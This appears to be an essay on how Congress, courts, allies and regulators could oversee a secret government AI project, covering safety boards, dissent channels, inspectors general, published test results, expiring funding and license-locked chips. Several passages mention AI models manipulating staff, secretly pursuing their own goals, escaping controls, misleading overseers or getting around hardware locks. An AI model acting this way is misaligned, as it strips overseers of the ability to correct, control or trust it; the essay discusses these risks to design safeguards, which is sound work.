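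No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is limited evidence that H is long for nuclear weapons. Nobody can calculate an average from wars that have not happened. People would also be much less likely to be around to study the record if a full-scale nuclear war had taken place, so the decades without one may owe something to luck. If H were 80 years and correction took 30, correction would come first 73% of the time, but the record can't establish that H is that long.

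There may also be less time to correct mistakes with AI than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody decides to use it or a fault sets it off, and its owners have strong reasons not to use it because the enemy could retaliate. An AI laboratory uses its systems every day, and each one may help to build a more capable successor, so the technology could advance while a committee is still investigating it.

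On the other hand, nuclear weapons can destroy a city within minutes of a single order, and no AI system has shown that it can do comparable damage. Nobody could safely rehearse a nuclear war, either, but AI developers can learn from small failures. When a model breaks into a company's systems, they can study the break-in and change how they train the next model.

Nuclear weapons were also of little use to a president against critics at home. Nixon had thousands of them in August 1974 and still had to resign, because they could not help him find a newspaper's source or change a senator's vote. A future president with a secret and very capable AI system might be able to use it to do both.

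## Arrangements that could shorten the delay

Congress would have the most power over a government AI project before the project worked. The founding law could include rules that expose problems sooner without publishing technical secrets. These rules would help even if they only partly succeeded. If irreversible harm takes three years on average, and politicians take two years to act once the secrecy ends, cutting the period of secrecy from ten years to one raises the chance that correction comes before the harm from 14% to 45%.

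### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features for a centralized project. She takes no position on whether the government should start one.

1. Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities.
2. Staff and leaders can halt training in an emergency, and the project stops at fixed checkpoints until its engineers show that it is safe to continue.
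3. A board with binding authority approves or forbids the riskiest steps.
4. An internal audit team checks the project's safety practices, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. A planning division tracks rival countries' progress and prepares for crises, including a coup by people inside the project.
6. A national laboratory develops ways to verify treaties that limit AI.
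7. A plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems receive and how much they may speed up the work.

The board would consist of civilian experts on catastrophic AI risk, and Congress would create it by statute. It would decide whether the project could train a larger model and what the project's staff could use the model for. At each checkpoint, engineers would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. In 1945, by contrast, the committee that advised on using the atomic bomb consulted four physicists who were not members and whose advice was not binding.

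An engineer who thought the work unsafe could use a dissent channel modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. In that system, a panel of three people, ideally from outside the engineer's chain of command, must resolve the complaint rather than just note it. A surrogate could argue the case so that managers never learned who had complained.

One arrangement would let even the most junior engineer halt a training run in an emergency. She would contact one designated person, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. She might then have an hour to justify the halt, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Toyota gives its production workers similar authority to stop the line. A spy could halt training just to delay the project, so Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause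 and a monitoring team quickly decides. That might be too slow if a model was already escaping.

These rules would mainly help managers who want to know about danger. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after a security alarm, and such a rule might have led someone to stop it. The rules would do less against managers who want to hide a danger, because urgent reports would go to the board, designated executive officials and the project's own auditors rather than to Congress. Legislators might hear later from an inspector general. The Pentagon already has to send its inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year, and all but the secret parts become public within 60 days.

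Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A president who believed China was catching up would then have a strong reason to replace the board.

### Watchdogs a president can fire

Replacing the board became easier after she wrote. On 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal at will. Officials who exercise the president's executive power must answer to him. A board that decided what a government laboratory could build would almost certainly exercise that power too.

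On the same day, the justices kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that this exception follows a tradition going back to the country's first two national banks. An AI board would have no such history to support a similar exception.

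But Congress can still set the rules for how a board votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, and a supermajority. Suppose a law forbade large training runs unless four of five confirmed members voted yes. The president could dismiss all five, but then nobody could approve the next large run.

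This works only because an empty board would stop the project. By contrast, inaction favors the executive at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. From January 2017 to March 2022, it had too few members to decide cases, and employees had to wait. Michigan Public's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory* (2025) reports that an appeals court later upheld President Trump's dismissal of one of its members.

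A determined president could still persuade the Senate to confirm loyalists to the AI board. He could also ignore the board and argue that Congress may not restrict his command of the armed forces. Someone with standing would then have to learn about the training run and sue him.

Inspectors general have even less protection. In January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 of them, who had covered all but two of the cabinet agencies. They received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. A judge later found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight who sued, partly because Trump could dismiss them again after giving Congress 30 days' notice, as CBS News explains. The White House also withheld money from the inspectors' coordinating council, forcing many of their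 websites offline. It restored the funding in November 2025, according to Legis1.

Congress could try to protect an AI inspector by letting a court appoint the inspector. The Constitution allows this for "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a president can personally dismiss them.

### Experts who work for Congress

A president cannot fire an inspector who works for Congress. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But in 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Such an inspector could therefore examine an AI project and report on it, but would need Congress to order the project to stop.

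A committee would need a right to current information and enough experts to understand it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had both. Its later history suggests that a committee should also include members who doubt the project's goals and replace some members regularly.

In November 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a new committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. It considers AI that takes over AI research dangerous and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds good evidence that AI research is moving rapidly toward full automation. It says people understand much less about how far this would speed up AI or what risks it would pose. A committee could investigate both questions.

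A joint select committee is usually a temporary body with members from both houses. It could bring together AI work that now falls to the armed services, intelligence, commerce and science committees, among others. Its power would depend on whether the resolution creating it let it subpoena witnesses, see special access programs and write legislation. The Church Committee, a select committee of the Senate alone, could not write legislation, but it published its findings on the NSA's collection of telegrams a little over nine months after the Senate created it.

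Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wants a Senate-only select committee in place from the start of the next Congress. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, proposes that both parties lead the committee and that it have subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. The Senate could create it without waiting for the House.

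A subpoena can take years to produce an answer. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. A committee investigating an AI project would do better to attach conditions to the project's next appropriation.

Congress would also have to hire people who could understand a technical report. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) calls for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. The office had some success assessing secret programs. In 1988 it warned that President Reagan's planned missile defense might well suffer a catastrophic software failure in its first real battle. The Pentagon kept part of the report secret, but members of Congress could use the rest in public debate.

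Congress now has fewer people for such work. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that committee staffs had shrunk by roughly 40%. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that lobbyists and companies have filled the gap, and suggests expanding the GAO's technology team as another remedy. New experts would still need access to classified information. Senator Rockefeller could not discuss the NSA's wiretapping with the experts Congress already had, so the law would have to guarantee a few cleared staff members the same briefings as their senators.

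### Opponents with security clearances

Courts could regain some of their role if lawyers with security clearances argued against the project in secret proceedings. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's independent lawyers seldom appear, but they have sometimes made a difference. In 2018 three of them argued against the FBI's procedures for searching Americans' communications, and the judge found the procedures unlawful. In July 2019 an appeals panel upheld the part of his ruling on record-keeping, and the FBI had to keep better records of its searches. The rulings became public that October.

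A law could require the AI project to seek a judge's permission before, for example, using a model to monitor Americans, and to pay a lawyer with a security clearance to oppose the request. Judges are well suited to deciding whether such monitoring is legal but would be much worse at deciding whether a model was secretly pursuing its own goals, so the lawyer would need technical advisers and a right to see the test records. Britain has used similar "special advocates" since 1997, but they generally cannot talk to the person they represent after seeing the secret evidence.

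The executive could avoid the judge by deciding that it did not need permission. President Bush did this when he authorized warrantless wiretapping in 2001. Because the government filed no application, the lawyers would have had nothing to oppose.

Someone inside the project would have to tell Congress. Existing law requires intelligence employees to notify their agency before they go to a committee, and a new law could remove that step. Each engineer could also have a secure way to contact the committee's cleared staff.

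The law could also cover more kinds of warning. It currently protects a government contractor who reports "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which might be hard to prove for an AI system that has not yet done anything wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. An engineer who reported that the safety tests were too easy might then qualify for protection.

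Managers could still revoke the clearance of an employee who spoke up, and she would probably have to seek a remedy inside the executive branch. Congress could instead let her go to an ordinary court, and require the project to keep paying her and preserve her access to the committee until the court ruled. This would remove much of the pressure to stay silent, though it could not make her colleagues trust her again.

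### Publishing the dangers without the designs

Nuclear weapons plants offer a precedent for publishing safety findings while keeping designs secret. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the plants. Its staff regularly publish reports on problems they find, although much of the work at the plants is classified. The Energy Department must give the board access and answer its recommendations, but can reject them.

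In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what the board's staff could see. Congress strengthened the board's right of access about a year and a half later, in December 2019. Congress probably acted partly because the board could complain in public.

An AI project could similarly keep its model weights and training methods secret while outsiders published the results of its safety tests. They might report every three months how often a model had escaped its controls or misled its overseers, and whether the engineers had fixed the cause. China would learn from some results how capable the model was, so officials would need a way to withhold details. But the evaluators should be able to announce that officials had removed a finding, and cleared legislators should be able to read it.

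METR had to negotiate its access to Anthropic, and a government project could refuse access. Congress could give METR's job to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the center in law. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a separate bill would direct the center to monitor how well AI systems develop their successors. Neither step would be enough if officials could stop the center's public reports, as they did in June 2026, so the law would also need to set dates for publishing them.

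Automatic release dates work poorly when the president can postpone them. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all remaining records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017 but let the president delay any whose release could still do identifiable harm. Trump and Biden both postponed releases, and thousands of documents stayed partly secret until 2025. An AI law could require release within months and allow a delay only if Congress voted for it.

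Managers could also tamper with the evidence before the release date. To make this detectable, the project could publish a daily code computed from its logs. The code would reveal nothing useful about the logs' contents, but it would no longer match them if someone later changed a single entry. Investigators could then tell that the logs had been altered, although they could not recover what was missing or learn about events that were never logged.

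### Authority that runs out

Expiry dates on laws give the legislature a second chance to decide, with more facts than it had the first time. The law behind the phone-records program expired on 1 June 2015, and Congress passed reforms the next day. Without that deadline, supporters of the program could have blocked any change by doing nothing.

Expiry had much less effect in June 2026, when Section 702 lapsed, because surveillance continued under court approvals already in force. To prevent this, an AI law would have to end every approval when the underlying authority expired. Officials may also interpret a time limit narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya beyond the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution allows, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities".

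Limits on funding are harder to reinterpret than other legal limits. The Constitution limits funding for the army to two years at a time, and officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided commit a crime. An AI project would need huge amounts of electricity and many new chips, so losing its funding would soon affect it. For a cutoff to work, Congress would have to ban transfers from other budgets, the method that hid the early cost of the atomic bomb, and stop the project from spending income from selling access to its models.

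Legislators might renew the project's funding automatically because they feared losing a race with China. They would at least have to vote on it, and the committee could publish the latest safety findings before the vote.

### Leaving some of the power elsewhere

A government could also supervise several developers instead of building a single project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how this might work. Companies would first tell the government about their largest training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval, then let independent experts test the model before its release. A company that refused could lose access to the most advanced chips.

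Regulators could check for secret training without reading anyone's code. In one proposal that Belfield discusses, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor does not learn what the chip is computing.

This approach depends on training that needs many chips in a few large data centers. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make the approach less useful. Regulation does not guarantee openness either, since the Trump administration kept even its framework for private models secret. But companies outside the government could still sue, and their customers and victims could complain.

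Belfield's other plan is a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that went well, and gradually absorb the remaining large projects. Training would take place at heavily guarded shared sites. He thinks such a partnership could be safer and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies.

Foreign courts and legislatures would also be outside an American president's control. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for the CIA's kidnapping of a Muslim cleric in Milan. American courts had punished only one contractor over the whole detention program. But allies can also help hide things, as Poland did when it let the CIA use a secret prison.

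A stronger partner may later exclude the others. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress stopped the United States from sharing most nuclear secrets with Britain. Allies could better guard against this if they kept some of the project's data centers on their own territory, or if training a new model required chips that each country controlled.

### Rules written before the project is powerful

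Under any of these arrangements, rules that officials accept while AI is weak may not bind them once it is strong. By then the armed forces might depend on the project, and stopping it might look like surrender to China. Anthropic, a private company, has already allowed for a similar situation. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that its safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead.

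The rules differ in what happens if the executive stops cooperating.

| Arrangement | Outside check it restores | If officials stop cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent channel and staff power to pause | None directly | Managers overrule the staff, and outsiders may never know |
| Inspector general | Legislature | The president dismisses the inspector |
| Committee with technical staff | Legislature | Officials withhold documents, but Congress can withhold money |
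| Cleared lawyers | Courts | Officials file no case |
| Outside evaluators with publication dates | Press and voters | A missing report warns the public |
| Board that must approve training | Legislature, through Senate confirmation | Further training is illegal |
| Expiring authority and money | Legislature | Further spending is illegal |
| Several regulated developers | Press, courts and legislature | Other companies can still compete and complain |
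| Allied partnership | Foreign courts and legislatures | Allies withdraw their staff, chips or data centers |

The dissent channel, the staff pause and the cleared lawyers depend most on the project's good faith. They would still be worth having, because many dangers come from mistakes that managers would want to correct. Funding that expires and a board whose approval is required depend less on good faith, because the executive cannot lawfully continue without someone else's consent. A president willing to break the law could ignore both for as long as soldiers, officials and suppliers kept working for him.

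Independent developers and allies who hold some of the chips depend least on the project's consent, since they would not need its permission to keep their own equipment. A president could not dismiss them. He could try to seize a company, but the seizure would be public and a judge could stop it. Taking equipment from an ally would be harder.

Hardware could also enforce an expiry date. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that need a license to operate, an idea that researchers at RAND developed mainly to support export controls. If Congress and several allies each held part of the key, the chips would stop working unless all of them renewed the license. RAND's researchers thought such chips might take several years to develop and deploy, although supporters of a more flexible design believed that 18 months of intensive work could produce good prototypes. A very capable AI might find a way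 around the lock, and a foreign government could cause havoc by stealing the keys. Congress would also have to require the locks before the project bought its chips, because officials who already had millions of unlocked chips would have little reason to replace them.
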